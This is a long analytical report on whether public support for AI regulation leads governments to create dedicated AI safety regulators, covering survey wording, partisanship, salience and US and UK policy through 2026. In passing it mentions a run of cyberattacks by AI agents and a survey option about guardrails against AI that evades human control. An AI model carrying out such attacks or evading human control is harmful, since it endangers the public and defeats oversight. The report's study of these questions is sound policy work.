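# Public support for AI safety regulators, and whether it leads to dedicated agencies

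## What a dedicated regulator is and how public opinion could bring one about

A dedicated regulator is a public body whose main task is to oversee one technology or sector, and which has legal power over the firms in it. Aviation and nuclear power have had such bodies for decades. Artificial intelligence for the most part has not, although surveys in many countries since 2023 have found majorities who want one. The British government, for example, set up an institute (AISI) in 2023 to test AI models. The institute has an international reputation, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator".

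The question of whether public support leads governments to create regulators is older than AI. Its terms need careful definition because politicians use "regulator" for bodies with very different powers, and pollsters use "support" for anything from a passing preference to a reason to change one's vote.

### Four tests

A body counts as a dedicated regulator here if it has a statutory basis, its own staff and budget, the power to demand information from firms, and the power to license, stop or fine them.

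A regulator has a statutory basis if the legislature created it by law, which means a minister or president alone cannot abolish it. In the United States, Congress creates agencies and gives them their authority through acts that also bind the president (Congressional Research Service, *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*). When the Trump administration moved against USAID, the foreign aid agency, in 2025, an analyst at the same service concluded that the president could not abolish it without Congress (The Hill, *Trump ‘does not have the authority to abolish’ USAID*). The administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes anyway and moved the rest into the State Department. A statute therefore makes an agency harder to abolish but doesn't guarantee its survival. Even Congress finds it hard to close an agency because so many interested parties have a stake in it, according to the Congressional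 Research Service's *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (2024), a history of the end of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

The British and American AI institutes, by comparison, were renamed by announcement. Kyle, a British minister, announced the name AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 and informed the responsible committee of MPs by letter ten days later (Kyle, 2025). The Commerce Secretary announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In July 2026 the British government scrapped its technology ministry and moved its dealings with its AI institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

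Staff and budget matter because they give politicians an easier way to control a regulator. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Institutional Arrangements* argues that regulators have a reason to serve politicians' short-term interests if politicians can remove them at will, and that control of their budget has a similar effect. Few regulators are wholly free of such control. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 economic regulators in 31 countries and found that more than a quarter needed the executive's approval to hire. In the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which covers 48 regulators, 88% received their budgets one year at a time. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. The typical agency in the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009*, a worldwide survey, sets its own organisation and personnel policy, and only a court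 can reverse its decisions, but politicians can still control its budget.

A regulator that cannot demand information learns only what firms choose to show it. The British institute relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this does not guarantee it will see a model before release or hear of an incident. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 also directs agencies to draw up a voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A bill that two members of the House introduced in November would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares the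 two).

The same order expressly rules out mandatory licences and permits for new models, so it does not meet the requirement of a power to license, stop or fine. The British MPs, by contrast, want a new statutory regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Two American bills from September 2026 go further. They would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the House version would ban training any system above a set amount of computation (initially 10<sup>25</sup> operations) until the department had its full staff and its safety rules. Neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

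A regulator can be dedicated and still answer to a minister. Political scientists such as Fabrizio Gilardi use the rules in an agency's constitution to measure its independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* describes this method, which they adopted from research on central banks. By the OECD's count, 87% of energy regulators in its member countries are independent, but only 50% of air transport regulators are. A dedicated regulator can also have a dual mandate, the duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, which none of the four tests would detect.

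### Four weaker forms

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies AI models, usually without power to order anything. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported, but the money came with no legal powers. CAISI, the US centre, has the expertise but "lacks money, authority and influence", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk reported that Congressman Jay Obernolte planned a bill to write the centre into law, which would give it little new power over firms. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make the centre an agency.

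An office inside a ministry can do more, since the ministry may hold legal powers of its own. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, had only a marginal role in the decision. Transformer attributes it to a contest among people who had influence with the president. The government did stop a product, which no safety institute can do, but the power belonged to a ministry with many other responsibilities.

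A coordinating authority brings existing agencies together and has little or no direct power over firms. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. The White House has a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, whose job is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* treats such arrangements as ways to bridge gaps between organisations. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a stronger version for Britain, a central body founded by statute that would convene the sector regulators and fill the gaps between them with its own authority, which would bring it close to being a dedicated regulator.

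A voluntary accord involves no public body. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed one that calls for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no common auditor appointed by the government.

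A government under pressure to regulate AI can offer any of these, usually before a legislature could pass a law. Counting them as regulators would overstate the influence of public opinion.

### Support, intensity and salience

Support is the share of people who take a given side. Intensity is how strongly they hold that view. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they judge politicians, and it can be low even when intensity is high. For example, a voter may feel strongly that AI needs a regulator and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

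In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 70% favour an AI agency but only 3% would change their vote over it. The incumbent, who won the last election by 540 votes to 460, votes against the agency. That goes against the wishes of 700 constituents, but only 30 of them will act on it, and some of those already voted for her opponent. If the 30 split as the district did, about 16 of them voted for her. Even if all 16 switch to her opponent, she wins again, 524 to 476. Had she won the last election by 510 to 490, she would have lost about 15 supporters and the seat.

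Suppose a disaster raises the 3% to 15%, and no one changes sides on the agency. About 81 of her voters leave, and she loses 459 to 541. A pollster who asked only about support would find 70% both before and after the disaster.

The example overstates the majority's influence, because it leaves out opponents who would shift their votes or money over the issue. If ten of the 30 would punish her for voting *for* the agency, a majority of 400 or more in the survey would shrink to a difference of ten voters.

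How much AI matters to voters is hard to measure. In one exit poll at the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the podcaster Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, put AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash. Both may be right, because a voter can have several major factors. Being angry about a nearby data centre is also not the same as wanting a safety regulator.

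### Routes from opinion to a new body

The obvious route is for voters to replace legislators who refuse to create an agency with others who will. The new majority must then be large enough to pass a law under the country's constitution. The 2026 midterms gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to vote against a president of their own party.

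Legislators may also act early because they anticipate what voters will punish. This influence is hard to detect, because a politician who avoids punishment leaves no election loss to observe. Legislators' own interests also get in the way. Lau and colleagues report that after the midterms some incoming committee leaders lobbied against even a select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

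A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm, such as a crash, that puts a problem on the political agenda. It affects an issue's salience more than public support for regulation. When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI was a side issue for him. He took personal charge of it about four months later, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute about the growing risks. Commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attribute the change to both. He announced the Cabinet committee and a push for international agreement in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. So far, the event has produced a coordinating authority, but the regulator that MPs asked for is still only a recommendation.

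In some American states, citizens can bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative, a law they propose by petition and pass by popular vote. There is no federal equivalent. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures of various kinds to restrict data centres. Congress can override state laws, including those passed by voters, with a national law, which is known as pre-emption. How many state laws it overrides depends on its wording. One federal AI bill under revision that month would pre-empt only state laws less strict than itself.

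### Routes that bypass the public

Governments have founded regulators for reasons that have little to do with voters. An expert commission, for example, can design a body and hand ministers a finished plan. In autumn 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a four-member panel on AI. It recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems, that the state license the auditors of AI companies, and that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Expert advice and voter pressure can mix, though. The panel followed a run of cyberattacks by AI agents, and Newsom is widely expected to run for president, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

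Industry sometimes asks for a regulator. A firm that faces fifty state laws may well prefer one national body, especially if the law creating it pre-empts state laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described in July 2026 how AI companies and the Trump administration might converge on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. A close copy of FINRA could fine its members, but it is doubtful that it would count as a public body.

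Foreign pressure is the route to a dedicated regulator that depends least on domestic opinion. The OECD observes that European Union directives drive the creation of independent regulators for energy and rail. Member states have to comply with these directives whatever their voters think.

### Sorting the cases

Without settling what caused what, we can establish for each case whether a majority favoured a regulator before the decision and whether the legislature founded one that passes the four tests.

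| | Regulator founded | No regulator founded |
|---|---|---|
| **High support** | The public may have brought it about, or another route may have got there first | Support was not enough |
| **Low support** | A route that bypasses the public was enough | What one would expect if opinion counts, and also if nothing else was pushing |

Congruence is agreement between what a majority wants and what the law is, as in the top left and bottom right cells. It does not show that the majority's preference caused the law. Establishing causation requires evidence of who proposed the agency, when, and what they feared. The date of the survey also matters, since people may come to like an agency after living with it.

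To tell whether public support leads to dedicated regulators, we need to compare the technologies that got one with those that didn't. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 technologies have been candidates for a regulator, and that majorities favoured one in 15 cases. Legislatures founded regulators for 6 of those 15 and for 2 of the other 5. Someone who studied only the 8 existing regulators would find that 6 of them, or 75%, had majority support when they were founded, and might conclude that public support leads to regulators. But legislatures founded regulators in 40% of cases with a majority and 40% without, so support made no difference in this example.

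Refusals are harder to study. Some are only delays. The British MPs want their bill in the next session of Parliament, and if they get it, the case will no longer count as a refusal. A refused agency may also leave only a failed bill and a few survey questions in an archive, whereas an existing agency has a founding act and often an official history. A proposal that no legislator took up can leave no record at all.

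## What American surveys on an AI regulator ask and find

Pollsters have asked Americans about a federal AI agency since January 2023, and each time a majority of between 55% and 80% has favoured one. Opinion may have shifted, but much of the difference probably comes from how pollsters phrased the question.

The earliest of these polls, the Monmouth University Poll (2023), compared the proposed agency with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator for medicines. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked registered voters about an agency in *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asked again, both nationally and in places with close midterm races, for *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026).

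The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked a narrower question, whether Congress should establish the government's existing AI testing centre in law. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported its first result, from January 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the second result and the wording of every question. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports the latest figure, from a Harris survey for a Harvard research centre.

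| Poll and date | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, January 2023 | 805 adults, random sample, by telephone | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", as the FDA does for drugs and medical devices | 55% for, 41% against, 4% don't know |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | 3,610 registered voters, online panel | New federal agency to enforce regulations, oversee AI development and give guidance on policy | 74% for |
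| AI Policy Institute for Transformer, January 2025 | 1,228 people | Authorising the US AI Safety Institute by law | 56% for |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 2,509 adults, online panels | New federal agency to watch AI programs for problems, set out good practice, recommend policy and "enforce regulation" | 80% for |
| Program for Public Consultation, May to June 2026 | 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts, online panels | The same | 75% to 83% for, depending on the place |
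| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, online panels | "authorizing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation through legislation" | 64% for, 17% against, 20% not sure |
| Harris for Harvard, reported by MediaPost, October 2026 | Voters | Regulation by "a bipartisan government agency" | 74% for |

These bodies have different powers. Monmouth respondents who knew what the FDA does would have pictured an agency that can keep a product off the market. The Maryland agency would enforce regulations, but the question doesn't specify whether it could license a model or stop one. CAISI, in the June 2026 question, only tests models, and a law that satisfied the 64% could leave it with no power over firms.

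The sponsors differ too. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but its director, Daniel Colson, used a campaigner's language when he told Transformer in 2025 that support was strong for "core policy asks". The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its own account of the June survey, also overstates the results. One heading puts Republican support above 65% for every oversight measure tested, but the institute's toplines show 62% for required safety review and 61% for government-led standards.

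The Maryland researchers and their partners say they do not advocate policies. However, one partner, Voice of the People, exists to give citizens more influence over government, and evidence of bipartisan agreement helps it do that. The researchers also chose their 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found majorities in both parties. This choice does not weaken the finding of 80% support for an AI agency, but it means the series cannot show how often the parties agree in general.

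Both organisations rely on opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys online, while Monmouth phoned a random sample and got the lowest figure in the table. The AI Policy Institute reports that YouGov, an established pollster, repeated a set of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This offers some reassurance about the panel but not about the wording, which YouGov kept identical.

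### Questions that leave the agency out

Pollsters with no evident stake in AI policy have asked questions that don't mention an agency, and they find majorities of about the same size. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults surveyed in March 2026 thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. In the University of Pennsylvania's summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% thought the government had done too little, 22% were content and 8% thought it had done too much. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026),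 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

Respondents give much the same answer whether or not they hear about an agency. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, for example, 64% supported writing CAISI into law and 64% supported restricting AI exports to adversary countries, though the two policies have little in common. Many respondents seem to have one opinion about AI, that somebody in authority should control it more, and to answer each question on that basis. If so, 74% or 80% support for an agency is good evidence that people want more control over AI, but much weaker evidence that they want an agency.

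### What moves the figure

Monmouth's comparison with the FDA tells respondents roughly what powers they would be granting, but their answers may also reflect their opinion of the FDA. Only 36% of Republicans in that poll favoured the proposed AI agency, against 70% of Democrats. Later polls don't suggest that the comparison explains the low Republican support. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2025 study by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, proposed government tests for programs that make important decisions about people and likened them to the tests for new drugs. Among Republicans, 84% were in favour.

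The words "federal agency" and a Democrat in the White House can't fully explain the lower Republican support in the Monmouth poll. Both also applied in February 2024, when 68% of Republicans in the Maryland survey backed a new agency. The Monmouth poll differed in that interviewers phoned people at random and read them a sentence, while the Maryland respondents had volunteered for a panel and read a briefing before answering.

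The briefing is the main feature of the Maryland method. Experts from each side of a debate check it, and respondents then rate arguments for and against each proposal before they give a view. In 2024 majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that regulation will stifle innovation, but larger majorities found the supporting arguments convincing. The pattern is clearest in the University of Maryland's figures on a different proposal, a treaty against autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% ended up in favour.

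Many people therefore agreed with arguments on both sides and still supported regulation, which suggests that their support can last when they hear both sides fairly. It is unclear whether it would last through a campaign over a real bill, when voters hear from lobbyists and party leaders and nobody checks that the two sides get equal space.

Offering "not sure" as an answer also changes the result. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and 4% did. The AI Policy Institute listed "not sure" as a choice, and 20% chose it when asked about CAISI. In June 2026, Verasight asked about independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and offered only degrees of support and opposition. It found 89% in support and 11% opposed. The same month, the AI Policy Institute asked about a bill to require safety tests before release, with "not sure"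 available, and found 71% in support, 13% opposed and 16% unsure. Because opposition was almost the same in both polls, undecided people seem mostly to favor regulation when they have to choose, though the two questions are not identical and Monmouth's 41% opposition is evidence against this.

### One survey, six answers

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 voters about government oversight of advanced models in several forms, six of which follow.

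| What the voter had to judge | For oversight | Against, or for the other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing before release, with an argument on each side | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| A formal safety review before release, with an argument on each side | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review like the one for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
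| A bill to require safety tests, with an argument on each side | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support rises by 19 points from the first row to the last, or about 190 people in this sample. Every row comes from the same sample, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the rise.

In the first row, voters read that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. The item in the last row includes no drawback to regulation. Its option without regulation leaves users responsible for any illegal activity, and the other option promises guardrails against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control. The institute writes that most of its items pair each option with "its strongest objection", but the item with the highest score does not.

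It is also hard to find anyone in government who proposes the losing option in that row. The dispute in Washington that June was over whether companies should have to submit models for review or could choose to, and voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. The 65% figure is therefore the better measure of public opinion on the decision the government faced.

Pollsters can even make a policy look popular or unpopular by choosing which alternative to offer. When the institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was guardrails, the ban lost by 21% to 66%. A news report could accurately give either 63% or 21% as the share of voters who chose the ban.

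The CAISI question has a similar but smaller problem. Before voters read what supporters and opponents say, they read that a future administration could "eliminate or weaken" the centre and that a law would make it stable. This is the main argument for the law, but the question presents it as background. If the institute asked its questions in the order it printed them, voters had also just answered 21 others about AI, including whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of it.

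Still, 64% support the CAISI law and 37% do not, even if we count everyone who was unsure as an opponent (the figures add to 101% because of rounding). Among those with an opinion, 79% are in favour. The sampling error is 4.2 points, so true support could be near 60%. Even then, flaws in the wording would have to account for more than ten points of support for the law to lack a majority.

### Agreement that somebody should do it

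Most voters want AI regulated, but they are divided on who should do it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 28% said the tech industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten didn't want AI regulated at all. In the same poll, 80% wanted a careful approach to AI development. Only 35% chose a national political institution, either Congress or the president, but the poll did not offer a dedicated agency as an answer, so it doesn't measure support for one.

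When Fox asked again in May 2026, it let people assign a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. The federal government was chosen by 51% and the tech industry by 54%. Many of the voters who call regulation urgent apparently see no conflict between public control and self-regulation, but a bill to create a regulator has to choose between them.

In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, only 1% of respondents could not say whether the government had regulated AI too much, too little or about enough, but 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Another 52% chose the federal government, the only answer that leads to a national regulator, and 15% chose the states. Half of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute would let the states regulate until Congress passes a law, and 16% would forbid them to.

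Support can shrink when a question gets more specific, as it did in Verasight's results. The 80% who would let the government block a system were judging one already found to be risky, a finding the company will usually dispute. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in such a dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% weren't sure. The government leads three to one among people with an opinion, but fewer than half of adults back it in these disputes, which would take up much of a regulator's time.

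More Americans want the government to regulate AI than trust it to do so well. In a 2023 Fox News poll, 76% of voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% thought it was up to the job. In 2026, Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge the safety of a model Anthropic had made. 56% said they didn't know enough to answer, 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Only 9% thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

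### Party

Democrats and Republicans have moved closer together on an AI agency. The gap in support between them was 34 points in the Monmouth poll, 13 in the 2024 Maryland survey and 6 in the national Maryland survey of 2026, which found 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans in favour. Support for putting the testing centre into law was 63% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 polling, and 67% and 66% in June 2026.

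Republicans account for most of that last change. The first poll ran from 19 to 21 January 2025, around Trump's inauguration, when the AI Safety Institute was still the body created under Joe Biden. By the second poll, it was under Trump and its name no longer included "safety." Some Republicans may like it better under their own president.

Other questions in the June 2026 survey fit this explanation. When a question described testing that the federal government was already doing, more Republicans than Democrats supported it (65% to 56%). When a question asked people to choose between required and voluntary review and mentioned no one in office, more Democrats than Republicans favored required review (70% to 62%). The sample included about 340 Republicans, so either gap could be due to chance. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had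 done too little, a gap too large to be due to chance. Democrats' answers to that question in 2026 partly reflect their views of Trump.

Voters who agree on a policy may still disagree about whom to trust with it. The spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate, would have regulated AI better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% thought she would have done better, while 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. The figures for the economy were 84% and 81%, so AI divides the parties slightly less. In a statement published by the Miami Herald (2026), Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that either party could benefit from the shared concern about AI if it persuaded the public that its approach was right. But the party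 that succeeds may claim the regulator as its own, and Republican support could then fall as quickly as it rose.

### How much it matters to voters

All these polls measure which side people take. Letting people name the issue themselves is a better way to measure salience, and Gallup does this every month. Its interviewers ask roughly 1,200 adults what they think is the most important problem facing the country, offer no list, and accept more than one answer.

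Gallup has no category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the July edition of the survey, less than 0.5% of respondents, or fewer than six people, named it in every month from January to July except April, when 1% did. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

A series of cyberattacks by AI agents followed that summer. In Gallup's running table of results, *Most Important Problem*, the technology category rose to 1% in August and stayed there in September. That is a change of perhaps half a dozen respondents, and it only returned the category to its April level. If the incidents of 2026 made AI more salient to the public, the answers to this question barely reflected it.

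Gallup's question may miss some concern about AI, because someone who fears losing their job to it might answer "unemployment" and be counted there. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July, so there can't be many such people. The midterm exit poll found far more voters who cared about AI, but its question mentioned AI by name and combined it with data centres.

Worry about AI has been growing for years. The share of Monmouth's respondents who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Fox News found 63% extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Still, people did not name AI as a problem unprompted. In the AI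 Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue, but they may mostly have been predicting other people's concerns.

Shortly after the Monmouth poll came out, Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that public desire for regulation was "far from sufficient" for a good government response. He also thought the main challenge would be to inform and equip the people in a position to act, not "making people care enough about AI to act at all". The first claim has held up well. The Gallup figures suggest the second was too optimistic, at least if caring enough means putting AI ahead of prices or immigration.

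High support is also more common than it sounds. The Maryland researchers found 106 policies that majorities of both parties favoured nationally in 2026, nearly all from bills in Congress or proposals from the executive. The proposal for an AI agency, with 80% support, is one of many that legislators must find time for. Humanitarian relief for disasters abroad had 90% support, including 89% of Republicans, a year after the Trump administration began dismantling USAID. Respondents in the competitive states and districts guessed, on average, that federal politicians decide as the majority would only 35% of the time.

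Opinion about data centres did shift in 2026. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys. Among them, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little about AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, none of which an AI safety regulator would have authority over.

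## The United States since 2023: majority support and no AI regulator in law

For a few months in 2023, a federal AI agency had the support of influential people as well as the public. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from firms that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, also testified in favour of an agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on what already existed. In September the two senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that proposed an independent body to license models, but neither chamber voted on it.

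### What presidents did instead

The Biden administration acted without Congress, through an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute days later. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute continued and was renamed CAISI in June 2025, but Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the science policy group FAS, puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

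Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before firms released powerful models.

The House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had promoted the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. The vote also did not commit anyone to passing federal AI rules or creating a federal regulator.

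Trump then pursued the same goal by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The administration's tone changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks made officials take the security risks seriously, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call what followed an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The June executive order on voluntary review assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design classified tests, but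 gave CAISI no leading role. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on Anthropic's two models, after a bipartisan group of legislators demanded to know their legal basis and a legal technology firm sued. The department reserved the right to reconsider.

The voluntary accord of September and the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton came next. None of these arrangements has a statutory basis. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

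### The bills of 2026

Most of the bills in Congress would give the work to an existing department, to private auditors, or to both. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years. The centre's standards would have remained voluntary, and the Commerce Secretary would have appointed its director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The largest developers would have been legally required to publish safety plans, pay for outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

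Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any firm that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have some duties, which grow with the firm's size. A firm with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would have to retain a private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, that could see the firm's unredacted records at any time. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these auditors and write the minimum rules for safety plans.

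If an auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (roughly, 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), the auditor must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model with a provisional order, which lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days, after which the Secretary needs a new finding. The firm can demand a quick hearing at which the government has to justify the order, and a firm that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

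These powers over firms are real and would rest on a statute, but the bill still falls short of creating a dedicated regulator, mainly because it does little to establish the office. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post, although the bill gives the holder 180 days to set up most of the system. None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary provides staff or a budget. The Commerce Secretary, not the new office, would have the power to stop a model.

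On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version. The new version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

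Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of a rival bill on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety plans, outside checks, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The announcement does not name the body that would hold this authority.

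The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the bill that would clearly create a regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause advanced AI development until the new regulator "is up and running" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Once the bill passed, firms would have reason to want the regulator set up quickly, whereas under the other bills they lose nothing if the government takes years to staff an office. Before it passed, they would have strong reason to fight it.

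In September 2025 Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models, whereas two years earlier he had proposed a licensing body (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises the bill). Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

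| Proposal | New body, existing body or auditors | Resulting powers | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Strengthens CAISI; relies on auditors | Voluntary standards from CAISI; fines of up to $1 million a day | Draft only; its authors split it into 11 bills, and those in the House Science Committee cleared it in July |
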